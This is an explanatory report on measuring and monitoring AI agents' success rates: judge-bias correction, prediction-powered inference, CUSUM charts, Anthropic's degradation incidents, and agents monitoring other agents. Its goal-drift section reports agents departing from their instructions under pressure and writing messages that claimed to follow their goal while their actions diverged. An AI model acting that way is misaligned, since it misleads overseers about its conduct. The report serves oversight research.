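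A method can still work if its assumption holds, and some assumptions are weaker than others. Chen, Zaharia and Zou allow the outcomes and a few features to change together, as when a firm's customers start cancelling more often in some states and less often in others. If the remaining features still relate to the outcome as before and differ enough between outcomes, the new data are enough to determine the accuracy. On real data sets, their method reduced the estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

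### Averaging confidence and comparing answers

A simpler method is to average the confidence scores. If they are calibrated, their average equals the success rate. But agents' stated confidence is usually much too high, so the overseer has to recalibrate the scores on past runs and assume the recalibration still holds for new ones.

Recalibrating all runs in the same way may not be enough. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) found that image classifiers tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool recalibrates each category separately and combines several confidence scores, which reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. An overseer of agents could recalibrate each type of task separately, given enough past runs of each.

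Agreement methods estimate a model's error rate as the share of inputs on which two models disagree, when both were trained on the same data from different random starting points. To see why this can work, suppose that on each question in a set, 80% of such models answer A and 20% answer B. Two randomly chosen models disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If A is right on 80% of these questions and B on the other 20%, a randomly chosen model is also wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

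The method fails when the models share a mistake. If two copies of the billing agent both confuse days with months, they agree on a wrong answer. In Garg and colleagues' tests on Amazon product reviews, the agreement estimate was off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for thresholded confidence.

### Newer methods and their errors

Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, designed IUPM, a method for data that change gradually. It matches each new input to similar inputs from the previous period, matches those to inputs from the period before, and so on back to the data with known labels. It then carries the labels forward along this chain. The method assumes that similar inputs in neighbouring periods have similar correct answers, and the possible error grows with every link.

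In one test, a model trained to tell male from female students in yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 had to classify portraits up to 2013. Its accuracy fell sharply after 1966, perhaps partly because men's hairstyles had come to resemble those of women in the 1930s. IUPM was the only method compared that captured the fall. For handwritten digits slowly rotated by 180 degrees, IUPM's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 48.4 for thresholded confidence. For photographs with gradually increasing blur and other distortions, the two methods' errors were much closer, at 5.4 and 6.6 points.

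IUPM also measures its own uncertainty and, when that uncertainty gets too high, selects the most uncertain inputs for labelling. On three artificial data sets, it was about as accurate with 10 to 15 rounds of this labelling as with 22 to 35 rounds on randomly chosen inputs. But each round involved labelling half of that period's inputs, which is more than most overseers of agents could label.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second model with much broader training. Their method, FRAP, blends the two models' predictions, scores how well the original model's answer matches the blend, and then applies a threshold as Garg and colleagues did. Across 18 image test sets, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method and about 8.5 for thresholded confidence, though FRAP came first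 on only six of the sets. Treating the broader model's answers as the truth raised the average error to 10.3 points.

All these methods can go badly wrong if the data shift for a reason they don't allow for. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one scenario, customers really did become less active. In another, a failed join between database tables recorded zero activity for half of the customers, who were as active as before. The table gives the average error for three ways of estimating the score, which runs from 0 to 1:

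| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Match new records to old ones and keep the old outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each of the two estimators worked well for one kind of change, but for the other kind it did worse than assuming no change. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked best. Leest and colleagues propose using records of the data pipeline to identify faults, then reproducing those faults and the change in customers in older data whose outcomes are known. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

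Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, mostly of images. Garg and colleagues' text tests used DistilBERT, a small language model they trained as a classifier, and Li, Zhao and colleagues leave language to future work. EarlyEval is a rough equivalent for agents, but it relies on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, which may not exist for a billing agent's next job. So for an agent, a drop in a label-free estimate is a good reason to check some runs, but a steady estimate is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

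### Correcting a model judge

Having people check a small number of runs makes the estimated success rate much more reliable. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 jobs a month. A model judge grades every run, people audit a few hundred, and the company uses the audit to correct for the judge's bias. That bias can be large, as the tests on agents' mistakes showed.

Say the judge passes 80% of all runs, and the audit shows that it passes 95% of good runs and 40% of bad ones. If θ is the true success rate, then:

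0.80 = 0.95θ + 0.40(1 − θ), so θ = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.727

The true success rate is about 73%. As a check, suppose 727 of every 1,000 runs are good. The judge passes 691 of them and 109 of the 273 bad ones, for a total of 800. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it for model judges and added a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

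This judge's two kinds of error cancel out when an agent succeeds on 89% of its runs. The judge overstates lower success rates and understates higher ones. It also makes differences between agents look smaller. If one agent succeeds on 60% of its runs and another on 80%, the judge passes 73% of the first agent's runs and 84% of the second's, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 11.

The denominator, 0.55 here, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. Because the formula divides by *J*, it multiplies every error in the measured rates by 1.8 when *J* is 0.55 and by 10 when *J* is 0.1.

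### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above models how the judge makes mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) contrasts such methods with ones that treat the judge's verdict as a useful signal without modelling its errors. The best known method of the second kind is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which takes the judge's pass rate on all runs and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the success rate on the audited runs.

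Suppose people audit 200 randomly chosen runs and find the following:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the run | 147 | 23 | 170 |
| Judge failed the run | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The audit alone gives a success rate of 152/200, or 76%. But the judge passed 85% of the audited runs and only 80% of all runs, so the audit sample happened to include too many runs that the judge passed. In the audit, the judge's pass rate was 85 − 76 = 9 points higher than the actual success rate, so PPI subtracts 9 points from 80% to get 71%.

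A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the judge deserves:

estimate = (success rate in the audit) + λ × (judge's pass rate on all other runs − judge's pass rate in the audit)

With λ = 0, the judge's verdicts don't affect the estimate, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. Here the best value is about 0.70, the difference between the success rates of the runs the judge passed (86.5%) and failed (16.7%). The estimate is 76% + 0.70 × (80% − 85%) = 72.5%. The company gets the same answer by weighting the audit's two success rates by the shares of the month's runs that the judge passed and failed, which gives 0.80 × 86.5% + 0.20 × 16.7% = 72.5%.

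*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the audit alone. The formula works whether the judge reads one answer or a long run. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for the method, explicitly includes multi-step runs.

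### How many runs to audit

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the variance of each estimate. For the judge in the example, with a true success rate of 73% and so many judged runs that the overall pass rate is practically exact, their formulas give these 95% margins of error, in percentage points:

| Runs audited | Audit alone | Correction by error rates | PPI | PPI++ |
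|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.7 | ±11.3 | ±7.3 | ±6.9 |
| 200 | ±6.2 | ±8.0 | ±5.2 | ±4.9 |
| 400 | ±4.4 | ±5.6 | ±3.7 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±3.6 | ±2.3 | ±2.2 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many audits. A margin of ±5 points requires about 190 audits with PPI++ and 305 without a judge.

With this judge, the correction by error rates is less precise than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found that this is common. In their analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad runs must be at least 85% accurate before the correction can beat the audit alone, even when half of the runs succeed, which is the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Chen, Lu and colleagues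 proved that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the correction by error rates, and that no method using the same data can beat PPI++ when verdicts are pass or fail.

The value of a judge is easier to see as an *effective sample size*, the number of audits that would give the same precision without it. In the example, 200 audits with PPI++ are as precise as 320 without the judge. If the judge passed only 10% of bad runs instead of 40%, the same 200 audits would be as precise as about 690. A weak judge adds little. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two answers 68% of the time. If its accuracy is the same whichever answer people prefer, and each answer wins half the time, 200 human verdicts with its help are only as precise as about 230 without it. In that case, a company would gain more from improving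 the judge's instructions than from having it read more runs.

These margins are unreliable for very small audits. With 20 audited runs and a success rate of 73%, the estimate depends on about five failures. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests using the bootstrap for small samples, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies. If the company only has to decide whether the agent meets a required standard, it can use the test described in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which keeps its error guarantee in small samples.

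### Reusing an old audit

Auditing is expensive, so a company may want to reuse last quarter's audit. Lee and colleagues showed that reusing an old audit affects the methods differently. Suppose the agent succeeded on 73% of its runs at the time of the audit, which measured the judge's behaviour exactly, and its success rate has since dropped to 50%. The judge still passes 95% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones, so it now passes 0.95 × 50% + 0.40 × 50% = 67.5% of all runs. Correcting by error rates gives (0.675 − 0.40)/0.55 = 50%, the true rate. PPI subtracts the old overstatement of about 7 points and gives 60%. PPI++ gives 64%.

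The assumptions are the same as before, with the judge's verdict in place of confidence. Correcting by error rates assumes label shift, and reusing the old audit in PPI++ assumes covariate shift. With a fresh random audit of the current runs, PPI++ needs neither assumption and is the better choice. With an old audit, correcting by error rates is safer, but only if the judge still passes the same share of good runs and the same share of bad runs as it did in that audit.

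A new version of the agent can easily change those shares. Suppose version 2 writes more convincing reports, so the judge passes 60% of its bad runs instead of 40%. Version 2 succeeds on 68% of its runs, five points fewer than version 1, but the judge passes 84%. Correcting that 84% with version 1's error rates gives 80%, which makes version 2 look seven points better than version 1.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same reversal in real data. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with a confidence interval, before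 trusting any corrected comparison. If the two values clearly differ, the company needs a separate audit for each version. If they don't, sharing an audit may still be unsafe, because a small audit can miss a real difference.

### Choosing the runs without biasing the estimate

The simplest safe method is to draw the audited runs at random from everything the agent did that month, including runs that crashed or hit a time limit. The people who check them should not see the judge's verdict, which could influence their own. They shouldn't replace runs that are hard to assess, since those may fail more often. If the auditors can't reach a verdict on 20 of 200 runs, the audit's success rate could differ by 10 percentage points depending on how those runs turned out, which is more than the statistical margin of error.

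A company can audit some kinds of run more heavily than others, as long as it corrects for this in the estimate. Suppose the judge passed 8,000 runs and failed 2,000, and people audit 100 from each group. They find 86 good runs among those the judge passed and 18 among those it failed. Pooling them gives 104/200, or 52%, which is too low because runs the judge failed make up half the audit but only a fifth of all runs. Each audited run represents 80 runs in the first group and 20 in the second. With those weights, the estimate is (86 × 80 + 18 × 20)/10,000, or 72.4%.

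Oversampling the runs the judge failed also makes the estimate of the success rate less precise. The equal split gives a margin of ±5.6 points, compared with ±4.9 if the company audits 160 of the runs the judge passed and 40 of those it failed. Most of the passed runs are good, but there are four times as many of them, so uncertainty about them affects the estimate more.

More elaborate schemes give each run its own chance of an audit, with a higher chance where the judge is less certain. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) and *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) address selective labelling. For a single month, a simple version is enough. Before it sees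 any outcomes, the company sets every run's chance of an audit above zero and records it. It then weights each audited run by one divided by that chance, so a run with a 2% chance counts as 50 runs. Very small chances are risky because one unlucky draw can move the whole estimate. Labelling only the most uncertain runs, as IUPM does, gives the other runs no chance of an audit. IUPM uses those labels to update its own model, but averaging them would give a biased success rate.

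Outcomes that come back unprompted are not a random sample either. Suppose customers complain about a third of the bad jobs and none of the good ones. If 2,727 of 10,000 jobs are bad, the company receives 909 complaints, and every outcome it knows is a failure. It can still use the complaints by counting those 909 jobs as failures and auditing a random sample of the other 9,091. If 80% of that sample is good, the estimated success rate is 0.80 × 9,091/10,000, or 73%.

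## Detecting gradual degradation

A monthly audit of 200 runs measures the success rate to within about five percentage points, and the difference between two months to within about seven. A company that compares each month with the last will therefore miss a decline of one point a month, and it won't detect a sudden fall until the month ends. It can instead update its evidence of a decline after each audited run.

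### Adding up the evidence

The standard tool is the *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The company chooses the normal success rate, say 80%, and a lower rate it wants to detect, say 70%. Each audited run then changes a running total by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, much like the evidence that a single run is failing:

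- a failure adds ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41
- a success subtracts 0.13, because ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13

If the total would fall below zero, the company resets it to zero. For example, a success, a failure, a success and two more failures bring the total to 0, 0.41, 0.27, 0.68 and 1.08 in turn. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold.

The reset keeps earlier good results from hiding a recent decline. Without it, 1,000 audited runs at the normal rate would bring the total to about −26. If the rate then fell to 70%, the total would take about 1,150 more audits to reach the threshold used below.

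With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91, the average time between false alarms is at least 1,000 audited runs. If the success rate falls to 70%, each run adds an average of 0.30 × 0.405 − 0.70 × 0.134 = 0.0282 to the chart's total, so the alarm takes roughly 6.91/0.0282 = 245 audited runs. If the rate falls to 50%, a chart designed to detect that fall takes about 31 runs, and the chart designed for 70% takes about 51.

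Completing 245 audits takes over five weeks at 200 audits a month, and nearly five years for a billing agent that does one job a week.

A slow decline is harder to catch. If the success rate falls by one point a month, the total does not tend to rise until the rate drops below about 75%. With 200 audits a month, the alarm would typically come after six or seven months. The company can shorten these delays by lowering the threshold, because the guarantee of 1,000 runs between false alarms is very cautious, and the true average for this chart is in the tens of thousands. A threshold of 3.2 still keeps the average above 1,000, and if the success rate falls to 70%, it cuts the delay from 245 audits to about 115. The company can easily find such a threshold by simulating the chart at the normal success rate.

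The chart doesn't show whether the agent got worse or the work got harder. If customers start sending messier databases, the success rate falls even though the agent hasn't changed. Keeping a separate chart for each type of job helps, but each chart then gets fewer audits.

### Charts that need no outcomes

Logs accumulate much faster than audits. A *conformal test martingale* uses the logs to test whether new runs still look like old ones. It scores how unusual each run is, for example by its length or perplexity, and ranks that score against those of all earlier runs. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.

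The monitor bets against that, using the same multipliers as the earlier fair game. It doubles its money when a new run ranks among the most unusual fifth, and otherwise keeps three-quarters of it. If nothing changes, the chance that $1 ever grows to $100 is at most 1%. If 40% of new runs start landing in the most unusual fifth, the money typically reaches $100 after about 44 runs, provided the history is long. As new runs join the ranking, runs like them gradually stop counting as unusual, so a very slow change may never trigger the alarm.

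This kind of alarm means only that the runs have changed. A new customer with a database three times the usual size would make runs longer without making them worse. The unannounced tax change described earlier would not set off the alarm.

To test specifically for harmful change, a company can train a model on past outcomes to flag runs that probably failed, and watch for a rise in the share of runs it flags. Suppose the model flags 60% of failures and 10% of successes. It would flag 20% of all runs when the success rate is 80%, and 25% when the rate is 70%. A CUSUM chart of the flags would need about 940 runs to detect that rise, almost four times as many as a chart of audited outcomes would need. But flagging a run costs almost nothing, and a company with 10,000 runs a month would complete 940 runs in about three days.

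The share of flagged jobs can also rise because the agent is getting unfamiliar jobs that it does well but with less confidence, so an alarm based on this share is a reason to run extra audits that week.

Slow change can also make the predictions unreliable. Koebler and colleagues trained a classifier on two crescent-shaped groups of points, rotated the groups two degrees at a time, and compared several ways of estimating the classifier's falling accuracy without labels. The confidence-based methods missed much of the decline. Matching the new points directly to the original ones worked at first, but its estimates became very inaccurate once the decline accelerated.

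### Fixed tasks on a schedule

A company can also have its agent repeat a fixed set of tasks with known answers every day. The results are available immediately, and a drop in the success rate can't be due to harder work because the tasks never change. This suits the weekly billing job. With 35 test conversions a day on copies of old databases, the company would have 245 results in a week.

Scheduled tasks can reveal the effects of changes to the model, the prompt or the tools, but not changes in the world. After the tax change, an agent still using the old rate would pass, because the stored answers use that rate too.

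They also tend to miss faults that affect only some users. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 80% to 40% on the requests it affects. The table shows how many test runs a CUSUM chart would need if the tests took the same routes through the system as customers' requests:

| Share of requests affected | Overall success rate | Test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.7% | over 200,000 |
| 16% | 73.6% | about 580 |
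| All requests on one faulty server, charted separately | 40% | about 18 |

Charting each server, platform and model version separately can detect a local fault thousands of times sooner than charting the overall average. But 50 charts produce false alarms about 50 times as often as one, so each needs a higher alarm threshold.

### Two declines that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes the fault behind the 0.8% and 16% in the table. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began wrongly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance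 Issues* (2025). Two other faults began around 25 August. One occasionally made nonsensical tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Users noticed Claude's degradation before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. McAllister gives several reasons, including that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can therefore miss an increase in mistakes along the way. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

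The damage was also uneven. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and later messages from the same user tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than the overall rate of 0.8% suggests, while most saw nothing wrong. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, it announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had identified the root causes of all the reported problems.

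In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and ran them continuously on production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release and worked on tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

In spring 2026, users were again the first to notice a decline, this time in Claude Code. The faults were in the software around the model, as Willison's summary explained. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and explains why its tests had not prevented them:

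| Change | In effect | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly lower quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Old reasoning cleared at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The bug affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it |
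| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The evaluations run before release showed no decline |

Only the last two were failures of detection. With the first, Anthropic had measured the loss and misjudged how much users would mind.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that by late April some users had cancelled their subscriptions and an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, it found that the instruction to write less had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The CUSUM chart described above would need about 2,500 runs to detect a fall of three points from 80%, so a small daily test could easily miss it.

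The bug that cleared old reasoning might have been easier to spot in billing data, because it also prevented the system from reusing stored text. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of tokens per turn in resumed sessions might have shown a jump within days, even though the company's quality tests did not reproduce the problem.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and it wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also plans to gradually release changes that could lower quality. A gradual release provides a comparison group, which a chart over time lacks. If a company assigns the new version to a random 10% of sessions, harder work or a change in users' mood will affect both groups alike, and the groups will differ only in which version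 they use.

### Assigning an agent to each component

Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026). People can't watch every chart when software changes that fast. The company's engineers have assigned a separate Claude to each component of their new source control system, such as the cache or the queue of changes waiting to merge. These agents, called "superfans", read the component's logs and telemetry (the measurements a system records about itself) and look for anything strange. The engineers report that superfans detect subtle problems that ordinary alerts miss, but they give no recall or false alarm rate, and they have kept the ordinary alerts.

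The software engineer Ben Congdon built a prototype, described in *Agentic Monitoring* (2026), in which one agent reads a service's code and writes a plan for monitoring it, a conventional program carries out the plan, and an agent investigates when something triggers an alarm. He found that this produced clearer signals and used far fewer tokens than having an agent watch continuously, though he doesn't give figures. A fixed plan can also be replayed on old data to measure its false alarm rate, which is harder with an agent that may look for something different each time.

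Anthropic's team for automated software testing also uses fixed rules to raise alarms and an agent to investigate them. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. That figure excludes the time before anybody opens an incident, which can be much longer. In the article's example, about 44 tests on a new service stopped running one morning, and a colleague reported it at ten that evening.

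An agent that monitors other agents can suffer from the same fault it is meant to detect. In August 2025, for example, a monitoring agent running on Sonnet 4 could have had its own requests sent to the wrong servers. Running the monitor on a different model is safer, as is keeping some alarms that don't depend on a model.

### Drift within a single run

The same agent can also depart from its instructions during one long run, which researchers call *goal drift*. Unlike in a stall or loop, the agent may keep working efficiently toward the wrong goal.

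Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift with a simulated investment fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave four models from 2024 a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails from colleagues then pushed the agent toward the other goal, without telling it to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invested according to its goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

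When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

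Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps. But when these models took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across versions of the test.

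This is a problem for overseers who hand a struggling run to a stronger model, as in OpenRouter's sample configuration for loops. The stronger model may adopt the mistaken goal along with the unfinished work. A short, fresh statement of the task might be safer than the full history, though Menon and colleagues didn't test that. They ran each trading experiment only ten times, and the effect of inherited context varied a lot between the trading simulation and one in which agents ranked hospital patients.

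Some agents recovered only partly. In a longer test, agents had to return to maximising profits after a period of minimising emissions. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the stocks they already held. A monitor that checked only their latest purchases would have found nothing wrong. In the billing job, an agent might likewise start reading dates correctly at step 100 without fixing the earlier records. A monitor therefore has to check the database as well as the agent's latest actions.

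### Instructions that disappear

In both sets of experiments, the agent drifted while its goal was still in its context. An instruction can also drop out of the context when a long run fills the context window and the software around the model replaces older messages with a summary that omits the instruction. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a certain rule, the chance that the rule survives 20 summaries is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

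The bug in Claude Code caused a related kind of loss. It deleted the agent's record of why it had made earlier choices but left its instructions in place. Anthropic did not publish how much this lowered the success rate.

Anand (2026), a data management consultant, describes a more serious, hypothetical case in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*. An agent checks company records for weeks, and an audit later finds that it stopped applying a rule on the ninth day. The example has no data behind it, and the rule the agent loses is in its system prompt. But most agent software resends that prompt with every call, so the rules most at risk are those a user adds later in the conversation.

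The company can prevent this simply by keeping those rules in a separate file and having a program insert the file after every summary. The program can also confirm that their exact text is in the context before each call. Neither measure ensures that the agent will follow the rules, as the drift experiments show.

### Checking whether a rule still holds

Anand suggests asking engineers to show how a system re-checks its original rules on days 4, 10 and 30. One way is to question the agent during the run. The overseer of the billing job could ask, "What has to happen before you send the invoices?" If the agent doesn't mention matching the monthly totals, it has probably lost the rule.

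A correct answer is weaker evidence. With a less explicit prompt, the agents in Menon and colleagues' tests often wrote messages that agreed with their goal while their investments departed from it. Planting a situation in which the rule matters is more informative. The overseer could add a test customer whose totals don't match and see whether the agent tries to send an invoice. If it does, a program would block the message.

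Asking can also change what the agent does next, because the question puts the rule back among the most recent text in its context. Arike and colleagues reduced drift with a more emphatic prompt, which suggests that reminders can work, although theirs came at the start of the run. If a question at step 100 reminds the agent to compare the totals at step 119, runs with planted questions will look more reliable than runs without them.

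The overseer can avoid this by copying the agent's context, asking the copy the question, and discarding the copy after it answers. The original agent never sees the question, and the check takes one extra model call. Testing with a planted situation also requires copying the environment.

A company can test whether asking changes behaviour by putting the question directly to the agent in a random half of its runs and using a program to count how often agents in each half break the rule. If 10% of the agents that weren't asked break it and 4% of those that were asked do, the company would need about 280 runs in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It could then ask the question in every run as a reminder, and use copies to measure how well agents are following the rule.
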